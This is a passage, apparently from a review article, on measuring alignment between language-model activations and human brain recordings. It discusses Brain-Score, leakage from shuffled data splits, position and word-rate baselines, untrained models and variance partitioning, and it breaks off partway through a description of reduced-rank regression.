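The researchers first used GloVe vectors to find electrodes that responded reliably to individual words, which gave them 160 in the left hemisphere. They fitted a separate regression for each electrode at 161 time lags, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. Predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the start of a word but were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it.

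This could mean that listeners anticipate words, or it could arise because neighbouring words are related, so that a word's vector contains information about the words just before it, which the brain is still processing. To test the second explanation, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, removed word pairs that recurred in the podcast, and added the previous word's vector to the regression. Information about the coming word remained in each case. When GPT-2 had failed to predict a word, the recordings matched its wrong guess before the word was spoken and the word the patients heard afterwards.

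These controls make anticipation a more likely explanation, but they mostly account for the immediately preceding word, and words in a story are related over much longer stretches. The researchers also assigned words to training and test data at random, so neighbouring words could end up in both.

GPT-2's activations predicted the recordings better than GloVe did. Their predictions were significant at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe's were not. When Goldstein and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over every occurrence of a word, the advantage disappeared. Swapping activations between occurrences of the same word also made predictions much worse. This is good evidence that GPT-2 scores higher because its activations reflect context. The test used only the 165 different words that occurred at least five times, so it is weaker evidence about rare words.

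### The Brain-Score platform

Anyone can now enter a model in Brain-Score, a public version of the 2021 comparison. Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, and MIT now develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. It first ranked vision models and later added language models.

To add a model to Brain-Score, a developer writes a short program that lets the platform send text to the model and collect its activations or behavioural predictions. Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* provides a ready-made version for models hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The developer also specifies which layer should represent the brain's language system, then uploads the program as a zip file or proposes it as a change to the project's public code. The platform tests the code automatically and adds the model if it passes.

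According to Brain-Score's *New Benchmark Tutorial*, a benchmark consists of an experiment, human data and a measure of similarity. The tutorial's main examples are the fMRI responses in Pereira2018 and the reading times in Futrell2018. Researchers can contribute their own benchmarks and keep the data private, so the platform can score models on data the models' developers never see. Brain-Score also hosts some ordinary machine-learning tests with no human data.

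Each benchmark has its own ceiling. The Pereira2018 ceiling again comes from leave-one-out prediction. The Futrell2018 ceiling comes from comparing one half of the readers with the other, and is 0.858 in the tutorial but 0.76 in the 2021 paper. A raw correlation of 0.60 would therefore score 0.70 on the platform and 0.79 in the paper.

Brain-Score's leaderboard lists each model's result on every benchmark and ranks models by their average score across all benchmarks. Its *Integrative Benchmarks* page justifies this ranking by arguing that the best model should explain all neural and behavioural data. Hundreds of language models are available, according to the documentation for BERG's *brainscore_language*, a tool that uses them to simulate fMRI responses to new sentences.

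Such an average can hide a poor result on speech. Across the three brain datasets from 2021, GPT-2 XL would average 0.77 if it scored 1.00 on both reading datasets and 0.32 on the spoken stories. A model that scored 0.90 on both reading datasets and 0.52 on the spoken stories would have the same average, although it would predict responses to speech much better. A leaderboard with several reading benchmarks and one listening benchmark will favour models that do well on reading.

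Averaging scores also makes more sense when they broadly agree, as brain and behavioural scores did in the 2021 language study. In vision, however, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found low and sometimes negative correlations between neural and behavioural scores in Brain-Score's data. The model with the highest average may then not be the best model of either the brain or behaviour.

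*BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a newer framework from Stanford, includes a natural-speech benchmark built on LeBel and colleagues' *Moth* recordings. Users choose the layer, one of 21 measures, and whether to predict each two-second scan or average the recording over a whole story. Averaging is faster but leaves only 27 data points per voxel, one per story, which is very few for a regression with hundreds of inputs. Because of these choices, two BBScore results for GPT-2 on the same stories could measure quite different things.

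### What changes the ranking

Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether models ranked similarly across datasets. Scores on the two experiments in Pereira2018 correlated at 0.94, but those experiments used similar material and shared some participants. Scores on Pereira2018 correlated at only 0.50 with those on Fedorenko2016 and at 0.63 with those on Blank2014. Scores on Pereira2018's written passages therefore account for about 40% of the variation in scores on Blank2014's spoken stories. That is enough to separate GloVe from a good transformer, but two transformers could easily rank in a different order on the two datasets.

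The language of the recordings can also change how models rank. *The Little Prince* recordings exist in English, Chinese and French, and *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) used them to test seven models against data from 112 people. LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, and Baichuan2-7B, trained mostly on Chinese, have matching architectures but showed opposite patterns across the languages. A model's score on an English-only benchmark would thus partly reflect the language it was trained on. However, *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* (2026) reports very similar scores on fMRI recordings of reading for models trained on languages from many different families. Whether training language matters may depend on the dataset, and where it doesn't matter, the score is poor at distinguishing between models.

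Using a different layer can change a score as much as using a better kind of model. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI results, middle layers scored 0.011 higher on average than the output layer, and representations that use context scored 0.010 to 0.016 higher in the main language areas than fixed word vectors. The best layer also varies by dataset. For GPT-2 XL, Schrimpf and colleagues found it in the middle or later part of the network for Pereira2018 and Blank2014 but earlier for Fedorenko2016, perhaps because Fedorenko2016 records responses to single words. A model that must use the same layer for every benchmark may therefore score below its best on some of them.

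The choice of brain regions also affects how models compare. Pasquiou and colleagues found that BERT's advantage over the LSTM was mostly around the auditory cortex, while its advantage over GPT-2 covered the whole language network. Scoring only the language network would shrink BERT's lead over the LSTM but preserve its lead over GPT-2.

### Are the gaps larger than the uncertainty?

Some gaps in brain scores are clearly real. GloVe did poorly on all three brain datasets in 2021, and Caucheteux and King's sample was large enough to measure the 0.011 difference between layers with a margin of about 0.001. Differences between the best models are much less certain. Fedorenko2016 and the part of Blank2014 used in 2021 have five participants each, and the error bars in the 2021 paper show how much scores varied between people, so they don't measure how precisely the study ranked the models.

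However, two models can differ even if their error bars overlap. All the models predict the same recordings, so a participant with noisy data lowers every model's score. The better test is to subtract one model's score from the other's for each participant and check whether the difference is consistent.

A difference between models that is consistent across people may still not hold for other texts. Each fifth of Fedorenko2016 used for testing contains only about 83 words. If one model happens to do better on those sentences, adding participants will make its lead look more certain without showing that the lead would hold on new sentences. Researchers can check this by resampling stories or passages as well as people, but there is little to resample in a dataset with only a few stories.

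Picking the top model out of 43 adds a further bias, because its score probably reflects some luck as well as a good match. Luck matters even more near the ceiling. If several models reach about 100% on Pereira2018, that dataset can't show which is best, and their order may depend mostly on noise.

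## Can a high score arise without any match in language processing?

A model with no information about language can get a high brain score if the test is poorly designed. On the recordings from the 2021 comparison, a model based only on which sentences, words or scans were close together in time scored about as high as GPT-2 XL, or higher. Critics and defenders of brain scores agree that such tests are flawed but disagree about how far the problem extends beyond those recordings.

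### How shuffled splits leak information

Brain responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar, partly because neighbouring sentences are about similar things and partly because blood flow, attention and the scanner change slowly. In a contiguous split, the data used to test the regression are an unbroken stretch of the recording, such as a whole story or passage. A shuffled split assigns individual moments to the training or test data at random, so most test moments fall directly between two training moments.

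An idealised signal shows how much this gives away. Suppose each sample has a correlation of φ with the next one, and that the signal has no other structure (a first-order autoregressive process). The best linear guess at a missing sample from its two neighbours is

x̂ₜ = φ / (1 + φ²) × (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁)

and the correlation between this guess and the true value is

r = √(2φ² / (1 + φ²))

If the correlation between adjacent samples, φ, is 0.8, a guess based only on a sample's two neighbours correlates with the sample at r = √(1.28 / 1.64), or about 0.88. The guess uses no information about what the person heard or read. If the analyst picks a fifth of the samples at random for testing, about 64% of them will have both neighbours in the training data and 96% will have at least one. With a contiguous split, a test sample ten steps from the nearest training sample correlates with it at only 0.11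 (0.8¹⁰).

The regression behind a brain score never receives the neighbouring responses as inputs, but it can reach them through the activations. The ridge regression formula can be rearranged to give the prediction for a test moment with activations x:

ŷ = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The term xᵀXᵀ measures how similar the activations at that moment are to those at each training moment. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training responses, and similar moments tend to get the most weight. Similar activations at neighbouring moments are enough for the regression to copy brain responses from one moment to the next. Language models produce such activations automatically, because consecutive sentences share most of their preceding text.

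### A baseline with no words

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), a baseline that has only this property. For Pereira2018, it is a table with one row and one column per sentence. Each row has its largest number in the sentence's own column, smaller numbers in the columns of nearby sentences from the same passage, and zeros for all other passages. The researchers made similar tables for the words in Fedorenko2016 and the scans in Blank2014. Because different passages have nothing in common in the table, OASM cannot predict responses to a passage missing from the training data, so it scores zero with contiguous splits.

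With shuffled splits, OASM beat GPT-2 XL on both experiments in Pereira2018 and reached 92% of GPT-2 XL's score on Fedorenko2016. On Blank2014, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. Hadidi and colleagues (2026), who include the main researchers from the 2024 study, repeated the comparison with ordinary and ridge regression and three ways of extracting activations. GPT-2 XL never significantly outperformed OASM on any of the three datasets.

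Two models can get the same score by predicting different parts of a recording, so the researchers also measured the overlap:

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_LLM

R²_LLM is the share of variance that the language model explains on its own, R²_simple is the share that the simple baseline explains on its own, and R²_both is the share that they explain together. Suppose these are 4.0%, 3.6% and 4.2%. Adding the language model to the baseline then explains another 0.6 percentage points of variance. This is 15% of the 4.0% that the language model explains on its own, so the baseline accounts for the other 85%.

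With shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. The figure for Fedorenko2016 may be lower because ECoG is faster than fMRI, so its signal carries over less from one moment to the next. Some of the variance OASM predicts probably comes from language, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. But neither OASM's results nor a high score with shuffled splits can show how much of the variance comes from language and how much from slow drift.

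AlKhamissi and colleagues also found a large effect. When they held out whole topics from Pereira2018 instead of random sentences, the raw scores of trained models fell by half.

### Which 2021 findings disappeared

If shuffled splits raised every model's score by the same amount, the 2021 rankings would still hold. Hadidi and colleagues tested this by rescoring 36 of the 43 models, and some newer ones, using contiguous splits and ridge regression.

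| 2021 finding | Result with contiguous splits |
|---|---|
| GPT-type models predict responses better than BERT-type models and recurrent networks | No consistent advantage on any dataset |
| Models that do well on one dataset do well on the others | One significant correlation in nine tests, when fixed word vectors are left out |
| Models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores | No significant correlation among models that use context |
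| Fixed word vectors score lower than models that use context | Still true on all three datasets |
| Untrained transformers score surprisingly well | Simple features account for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explains |

The correlation between models' brain-alignment scores and their next-word prediction performance was the main evidence for the claim that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. With contiguous train-test splits, this correlation is significant only if the comparison includes fixed word vectors such as GloVe, which do poorly on both measures. It therefore shows that using context raises the score, but not that better word prediction raises it further in models that already use context.

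The shuffled splits also changed which layers scored best. In Pereira2018, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the researchers extracted the activations. A study that used shuffled splits to find GPT-2 XL's most brain-like layer could therefore have picked one that scores among the worst with contiguous splits.

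The extraction method can also favour one type of model, even with contiguous splits. Each response in Pereira2018 covers a whole sentence, so the analyst has to derive one representation from the activations of many tokens. The 2021 study used only the last token, which is always a full stop, and GPT-type models then significantly outperformed BERT-type models in 51% of pairwise comparisons. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over the sentence, the figure fell below 10%. A likely reason is that a GPT-type model processes only the last token with the whole sentence as context, whereas BERT processes every token that way, so there is less need for BERT's activations at the full stop to summarise the sentence.

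Hadidi and colleagues also found that, for Pereira2018, the 2021 study mistakenly gave the models text from other passages on the same topic as context, in addition to the earlier sentences of the current passage.

### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits prevent a regression from copying neighbouring responses, but it may still predict responses from position in the text. If the brain responds differently to the first sentence of a passage or the beginning of a story, the regression can learn that pattern from some passages and apply it to others without using their content.

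Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate. For Pereira2018, it contains each sentence's word count and position in its passage. For Fedorenko2016, where all sentences are the same length, it contains only each word's position. For Blank2014, it contains the number of words in each two-second scan and a value that rises at the start of a story and then levels off. This baseline did about as well as fixed word vectors on Pereira2018, rivalled full language models on Fedorenko2016 and beat them on Blank2014.

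The 2024 study gives the clearest breakdown for Pereira2018. In the 384-sentence experiment, position and sentence length explained 1.3% of the variance. Adding fixed word vectors raised this to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for GPT-2 XL. In the 243-sentence experiment, position and sentence length explained 3.1%, and adding fixed word vectors raised this to 4.0%, more than GPT-2 XL's 3.7%.

In the 2026 analysis, position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018. Position alone accounted for over 80% in Fedorenko2016, and position and word rate together accounted for nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT-2 XL to these baselines significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the 60 brain regions in Blank2014. Three other language models gave similar results.

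These figures mean different things. GloVe contains information about word meaning, so the 85% for Pereira2018 includes a real, if basic, match in language. It mainly shows that the dataset gives little evidence of a match in how models and people use context. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises steadily over the course of a sentence, which the neuroscientists who recorded it interpreted as a sign that the reader is building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict this rise whatever its cause. The Blank2014 result is the least informative, because Ω becomes unstable when a language model explains almost nothing, and Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted Blank2014 no better than chance with contiguous splits.

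Small datasets also favour simple baselines. A regression on GPT-2 XL fits 1,600 weights from a few hundred sentences, while one on position and sentence length fits only five. Ridge regression reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. The language model might therefore add more in a dataset with many hours of recordings from each person.

Position can also affect scores for natural speech. Hadidi and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth with first identifying this problem. The study found position-related signals in the first 100 seconds of stories, and the researchers removed that part from their test data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also reports that positional information is key to models' brain scores. However, models that read in both directions did nearly as well without explicit position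 information, possibly because they can infer it from the text.

### How far does the criticism reach?

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Samuel Nastase, lead author on the Narratives collection paper, replies in detail to the preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' study. He calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological mistakes, but his main worry is that readers will use these mistakes to dismiss encoding models in general.

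According to the review, many research groups never used shuffled splits. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King state in several papers that they used contiguous splits. Huth's laboratory usually tests the regression on a story that was not used to fit it, and a 2022 study by Mariya Toneva and colleagues kept separate scanner runs apart. Nastase says that work from Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton also avoided shuffled splits, but acknowledges that the list is a biased selection of familiar work.

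Hadidi and colleagues surveyed the literature and found eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which stated this choice clearly. Seven of the eight used one or more of the three datasets from the 2021 comparison. Of 28 studies that used other brain recordings, only one had shuffled splits. The leakage problem is therefore serious for a small, influential group of papers and rare elsewhere.

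Nastase also argues that the three datasets are too small and unusual to represent the field. They have ten, five and five participants, and two use short written texts presented at a fixed pace. The starts and stops of such an experiment can affect the brain signal more than the meaning of the sentences does. These texts may also be too simple or too dull to show what a language model can predict.

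The choice of brain regions could make this worse. The 2021 study scored only the language network, where activity tends to be high for all sentences, but a brain score depends on how activity varies between sentences. Nastase suggests that voxels in the network may be unusually easy to predict from position and word rate, and notes that language models also predict many voxels outside it. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation and did not test other regions.

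Nastase's third argument is that the link between brain alignment and next-word prediction appears in larger datasets. The review cites Caucheteux and King's recordings of about 100 people and a 2024 study by Antonello and Huth in which each participant heard five hours of stories. The first is weaker support than it seems, because its participants read isolated sentences and the link broke down among the best models. Antonello and Huth's result is more relevant to natural speech. Hadidi and colleagues now cite it along with two other studies that found positive correlations among pretrained models, and describe the evidence outside the 2021 datasets as mixed but leaning positive. But models that predict words better are often larger, so the correlation can't show that word prediction itself is responsible for the higher alignment scores.

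The review also notes that controlling for word rate is not new. In their 2016 study of spoken stories, Huth and colleagues included word rate, phoneme rate and phonemes alongside word meaning. Fewer studies control for position, which means that many studies of natural speech have dealt with only part of the problem.

The published paper makes narrower claims than the preprint. Hadidi and colleagues titled the preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and in its abstract they attributed interesting connections in the three datasets "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. In the 2026 title they claim only that spurious alignment "can emerge" from such problems, and they add in the paper that many studies avoid them. They also changed some methods that Nastase had questioned, but their main findings stayed the same. One change was to rescale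 the activations using only the training data, because including test data is another form of leakage.

### What do untrained models show?

The 2021 study took the high scores of untrained transformers as a sign that the architecture itself resembles the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that part of this score remains after the leakage is removed. When they held out whole topics, untrained models lost more of their score than trained models did, but still reached about 50% of the trained models' score.

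To find out where this score comes from, AlKhamissi and colleagues built small untrained networks and removed one component at a time. Networks that combined information from several words scored higher than those that used only the last token, and even a simple average over the tokens scored fairly well. Within a single transformer block, the highest scores came from combining attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier words, with position information. The researchers concluded that the score comes from integrating context.

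Hadidi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that untrained models predict brain activity through position and word rate. On all three of their datasets, these features accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Adding the untrained model to a baseline of these features did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues explain how random weights can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token depending on its position in the text. In an untrained model these numbers are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position get similar activations. Sentence length has an effect because the model's activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When the analyst sums activations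 over a sentence, longer sentences therefore get larger totals. In the experiment with 384 sentences, the input layer scored best in six of ten random initialisations. The model has not yet combined any words at that layer, so the layer's score can't come from attention.

These results are compatible with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that position information matters. Holding out whole topics can't settle the disagreement, because position and sentence length still vary in the same way across topics. AlKhamissi and colleagues' main analyses have no baseline for these two features, so the remaining 50% could come largely from position and sentence length.

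One of their results suggests that something besides position and length contributes. Untrained models given the real text scored higher than trained models given random tokens. The random sequences were as long as the real text, so position and length alone should have helped both. The difference could come from word identity, because an untrained model gives the same word similar activations each time it appears. However, random tokens may also change a trained model's activations in ways that make position harder to read out.

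For the three datasets both groups used, Hadidi and colleagues have the better evidence because they tested the simple explanation directly. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Tuckute2024 and Narratives, and nobody has shown that the same explanation works for those two. Tuckute2024 would be a particularly useful test because all its sentences have six words and stand alone, so neither word count nor position in a passage can predict the response.

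### Stricter controls on natural speech

Two papers by Xiao Jia apply stricter controls to the podcast, Brain Treebank and MEG-MASC recordings, all of which contain natural speech. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, published in May, introduces a set of four tests called L-PACT. They ask whether:

- the model's activations predict held-out recordings better than simple features and a set of control features do;
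- the model's pattern of matches across electrodes or sensors resembles the pattern of matches between different parts of the brain;
- removing one kind of information from the activations, such as how surprising each word is, mainly harms the predictions that should depend on it;
- the match is large compared with the reliability of the recordings.

A result counts as alignment only if it passes all four tests and holds up across recordings. Jia evaluated 146 combinations of model, dataset and other settings, and none passed any of the tests.

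The real activations must score higher than every control. Some controls are random numbers with as many columns as the real activations, or with the same similarity between neighbouring moments. Another shifts the real activations along the recording so that they no longer line up with the words. Others shuffle the words, reset the context at each sentence or swap the model's layers.

This rule can reject a real match. If eight controls had no signal and their errors were independent and equally large, the best of them would on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above zero by chance. Some of the controls also contain information about language. For example, activations from another layer of the same model can predict brain responses for the same reasons as the original layer. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb variance from language.

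A more basic problem is that only 35 of L-PACT's 414 raw model scores were positive, which left the controls almost nothing to explain. If the predictions were unrelated to the recordings, about half of the correlations should be positive by chance. So few positive scores suggest a fault in how the analysis matched or fitted the data, unless many of the 414 scores are not correlations. Most of the comparisons (378) also come from MEG-MASC, which has the noisiest type of recording.

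Zada and colleagues had more success with the same podcast recordings, finding a positive result for GPT-2 XL. They trained and tested on separate halves, so shuffled splits can't explain the result. Position or other simple features could still account for part of it, but L-PACT can't show this without first finding the signal.

Jia checked whether the analysis could detect known signals, and it detected an artificial signal and repeatable brain activity in Brain Treebank. But the artificial signal was so strong that predictions correlated at 0.99 with the simulated responses, far higher than in real recordings. On the podcast, loudness predicted responses better than the controls did in six of eight usable recordings, but none of 180 other checks for low-level responses succeeded. An analysis that misses these responses could easily miss a weak response to language.

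Jia (June 2026) reports a more positive result in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, using eight models with fewer than two billion parameters each. Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and type of language information, 67 predicted the recordings better than both the simple features and the controls. Of these, 38 came from Brain Treebank, 29 from the podcast and none from MEG-MASC.

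Only 5,541 of 11,232 raw correlations (49%) were positive, about what chance would produce, although the paper describes positive predictions as widespread. The average correlation per participant was 0.006 for Brain Treebank, 0.003 for the podcast and almost exactly zero for MEG-MASC, and none was clearly different from zero. On average, the language models also did worse than the best control on all three datasets. Activations at the correct time predicted responses only 0.002 better than the same activations shifted in time, so the particular words that people heard made almost no difference to the predictions.

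The 67 successes could still reflect a real effect at some electrodes or in some participants, which averaging would hide. But the combinations reuse the same recordings and related activations, so they are not 67 independent findings. The successes are also spread across all eight models, and 18 of them come from the input layer, which has no information about context.

The June paper therefore doesn't provide strong evidence that language models' predictions survive strict controls, and the May paper doesn't provide strong evidence that they fail. The two papers also share an author and recordings, so they are not independent. A more informative study would reproduce Zada and colleagues' result on the podcast, then add position, word rate and Jia's other controls one at a time to see how much of the score remains.

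## What information in the model earns the score?

A language model's activations for a word contain information about the word's identity, meaning, part of speech and place in the sentence, among other things. Any of this information can help a regression predict a brain recording, and researchers can't tell from the brain score alone which information helped. To find out, they compare the activations with features whose content they already know, or they alter the text or the model and measure how the score changes.

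### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning separates what only the model explains from what simpler features also explain. The analyst fits one regression on the model's activations (A), one on the simpler features (B) and one on both together, then subtracts:

unique to A = R²_AB − R²_B

unique to B = R²_AB − R²_A

shared = R²_A + R²_B − R²_AB

Suppose the activations explain 5.0% of the variance at one electrode, loudness and phonemes explain 4.0%, and all of them together explain 5.5%. The activations add 1.5 percentage points to what loudness and phonemes explain, and loudness and phonemes add 0.5 points to what the activations explain. The remaining 3.5 points are shared, so loudness and phonemes account for 70% of what the activations explain (3.5 / 5.0). Hadidi and colleagues used this percentage, the overlap measure Ω, for position and word rate.

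Shared variance doesn't show that the model computes loudness, or that the brain represents it in the same form. The overlap could arise because speakers tend to stress certain words. The variance unique to the model also depends on how well the analyst measured the simpler features. If the measure of loudness is crude, some of the brain's response to loudness may count as unique to the model. Adding the activations may even lower the score on held-out data, because a regression with more inputs can overfit, and their unique part is then negative.

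### Speech models

Speech models take in sound instead of text. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* applies variance partitioning to three of them, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, using the podcast ECoG recordings and contiguous splits. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, while HuBERT and WavLM were trained to fill in missing stretches of audio.

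The researchers described the podcast with six sets of features. Two cover the sound, one gives the probability that someone is speaking, and three cover phonemes, grammar and meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about every word, such as whether it expresses a personal value or belief. GPT-4 answered each question once for the word alone, once with the previous 1.5 seconds of speech as context, and once with the previous 3 seconds.

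Together, the six sets accounted for over 95% of the variance that the models' earliest layers explained and over 75% of what the latest layers explained. Most of the match therefore involves information that researchers can already describe. Because the six sets include grammar and meaning, this result doesn't show that the models match the brain only on sound. Researchers don't yet know what makes up the rest of the match, which grew with layer depth and model size and was largest in temporal and frontal areas involved in higher-level language processing.

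No single layer contained all the useful information. HuBERT's first layer captured 90% of the variance that sound frequencies explained, but this fell as low as 61% in later layers, while the figure for phonemes rose to 95%. Adding the six feature sets to Whisper's best layer raised its average correlation from 0.073 to 0.085. Adding an early layer or a second speech model, which brought in about as many extra inputs, raised it only to 0.075. (These averages are low because most of the 1,268 electrodes lie outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes reached about 0.7.)

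To test for meaning specifically, the researchers looked at part of the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area. GPT-4's answers explained some variance there beyond what sound, phonemes and grammar explained. The speech models accounted for about 40% of this extra variance. Larger models accounted for more of it, and so did models that received more audio, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. The effect of longer audio makes it less likely that an overlooked acoustic feature explains the result, because such features usually depend on much shorter stretches of sound.

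In 2024, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues concluded that speech models lack important brain-relevant meaning. They used middle layers of a small version of Whisper, where the 2026 analysis also finds very little such meaning, so the two results are compatible. Even the largest speech models miss more than half of the meaning-related variance that GPT-4's answers capture. However, the 40% figure comes from nine patients and a single podcast, so it could be quite different for other recordings.

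### Word meaning and word order

In text models, the main question is whether the score comes from the meanings of individual words or from how a sentence combines them. Carina Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering the Pereira2018 sentences. They fitted a regression on a model's activations for the original sentences and then tested it with activations for the altered ones, according to *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages*. Changes to meaning lowered the score significantly more than changes to syntax. Kauf and colleagues concluded that word meaning is the main source of the match.

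Pereira2018 is a weak test of syntax. Most of GPT-2 XL's score on it comes from simple features (sentence position, sentence length and fixed word vectors) that don't change when the words in a sentence are reordered. Reordering could therefore leave the score largely intact even if the model and the brain both represented syntax. In ordinary sentences, the words also reveal much of the structure, whatever their order. A reader who sees "dog", "postman" and "bit" in any order can guess that the dog bit the postman.

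Some sentences don't allow such guesses. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events (Dolan, 2026, *Human brains track who did what to whom*). *When word order matters*, a study in *eLife*, uses 108 sentences written to separate structure from word meaning. Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, and the researchers compared the recordings with language models' activations using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

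The transformers all matched the brain poorly. They did better than models that ignore word order, but significantly worse than models that explicitly encode the relations between words, such as who acts and who is acted upon. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a related problem without using brain recordings. In four language models, the similarity between sentences did not follow people's judgements, which take account of who did what to whom.

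These findings support Kauf and colleagues' conclusion. If the brain represents who did what to whom and the models' activations mostly reflect other things, then the score on ordinary sentences probably comes from those other things. But RSA, unlike regression, can't single out the useful activations, so it could miss information about roles in a small part of them. The *eLife* study therefore shows that roles have little effect on how similar a model's activations are for different sentences, but not that the model lacks information about roles.

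Context also contributes to the match beyond the meanings of single words, as Goldstein and colleagues showed in their test with swapped activations. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, argue that word-level information can't explain the whole match. Syntax may still play only a small role, because context also helps identify which sense of a word the speaker intends and what the story is about.

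### Predicting the brain with 35 questions

If much of the score comes from word meaning and topic, a short list of facts about the text should predict brain responses about as well as a language model does. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They collected 606 yes-or-no questions, some written by GPT-4, and had language models answer them for every ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories. A selection procedure then kept 35 questions that predicted brain responses well and differed from one another, such as whether the text mentions a specific location and whether it includes dialogue.

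The answers to these 35 questions predicted responses with an average correlation of 0.097, about 14% higher than an older set of 985 word features. Across eight people, they predicted responses 12% better than the activations of LLaMA, a much larger model than GPT-2 XL. On the podcast ECoG recordings, the answers combined with sound frequencies roughly matched GPT-2 XL at many time lags.

LLaMA may contain the information in these answers, since language models supplied them. A regression with 35 inputs is also much easier to fit than one with thousands. When Singh and colleagues used only about 75 minutes of stories for training, the advantage over the best alternative grew to 43%, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from needing less data. Still, the result shows that 35 simple facts about the text are enough to reach a language model's score on these recordings.

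Researchers can also use the questions to test the explanation experimentally. Singh and colleagues created new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one of the 35 questions and recorded one participant's responses. In the 1% of voxels that the questions predicted best, the regression weights correlated with the new responses at 0.43 on average, although only eight of the 35 correlations were individually significant. Although it comes from one person, this is better evidence than variance partitioning that these voxels respond to the named content, because the researchers deliberately changed the content.

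*Back to the Feature* (2026) instead analyzes the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe the activations as a list of features, most of which are inactive for any given word. In ECoG recordings of people listening to a story, the features that predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus differed from those that predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus. The predictive features also differed before and after a word began. In the original activations, the same dimensions had seemed to matter everywhere because each one mixed several features.

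### Why middle layers score best

A language model's last layer is best at predicting the next word, but its middle layers usually predict brain activity best. Cheng and colleagues used this difference to test whether the score comes from next-word prediction or from the range of information in the activations. In their six text models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was between 40% and 70% of the way through.

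To estimate this range, Cheng and colleagues measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its activations vary. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube, for example, takes up three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The measurements used 10,000 random 20-word passages unrelated to the brain recordings.

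Intrinsic dimension peaked in or near the layers that predicted the brain best. Across the layers of the text models, it had a rank correlation of 0.88 with fMRI scores and 0.83 with ECoG scores. Next-token prediction error had weaker correlations of −0.63 and −0.31. Brain scores and intrinsic dimension rose as the largest Pythia model trained. Higher-level information about sentences was easiest to extract near the peak in intrinsic dimension, while surface information such as sentence length wasn't.

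High intrinsic dimension alone is not enough to earn a high score. Cheng and colleagues gave each word random numbers and expanded them into features with higher intrinsic dimensions than the models' best layers. These features scored only about 0.04 at predicting fMRI responses, compared with more than 0.1 for the models. The sources of the match also differed across the brain. Text models predicted some voxels near the primary auditory cortex quite well, but scores there did not follow intrinsic dimension.

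Cheng and colleagues conclude that the match comes from abstract meaning and not from next-word prediction. Their results are good evidence that the best-matching layers contain a wide range of information about language, but weaker evidence against a role for prediction. As they acknowledge, the middle layers help the last layer predict the next word. Learning to predict words could therefore still be why the middle layers contain this information. Intrinsic dimension also can't identify the information, which could be anything from grammar to topic.

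### How much of a layer does the score use?

A brain score may depend on only a small part of the information in a layer. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured the size of this part as the number of different weighted sums of the activations, or directions, needed to predict all the voxels or electrodes in a dataset. A single voxel always needs only one direction, because a linear regression predicts it from one weighted sum of all the activations.

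They used reduced-rank regression, which works as follows:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the activations, X, to all the responses at once. This gives a table of weights, W, and a table of predictions, Ŷ = XW.
2. Find the k patterns across voxels or electrodes that account for the most variation in Ŷ, using a singular value decomposition. These patterns form the columns of a table, V_k.
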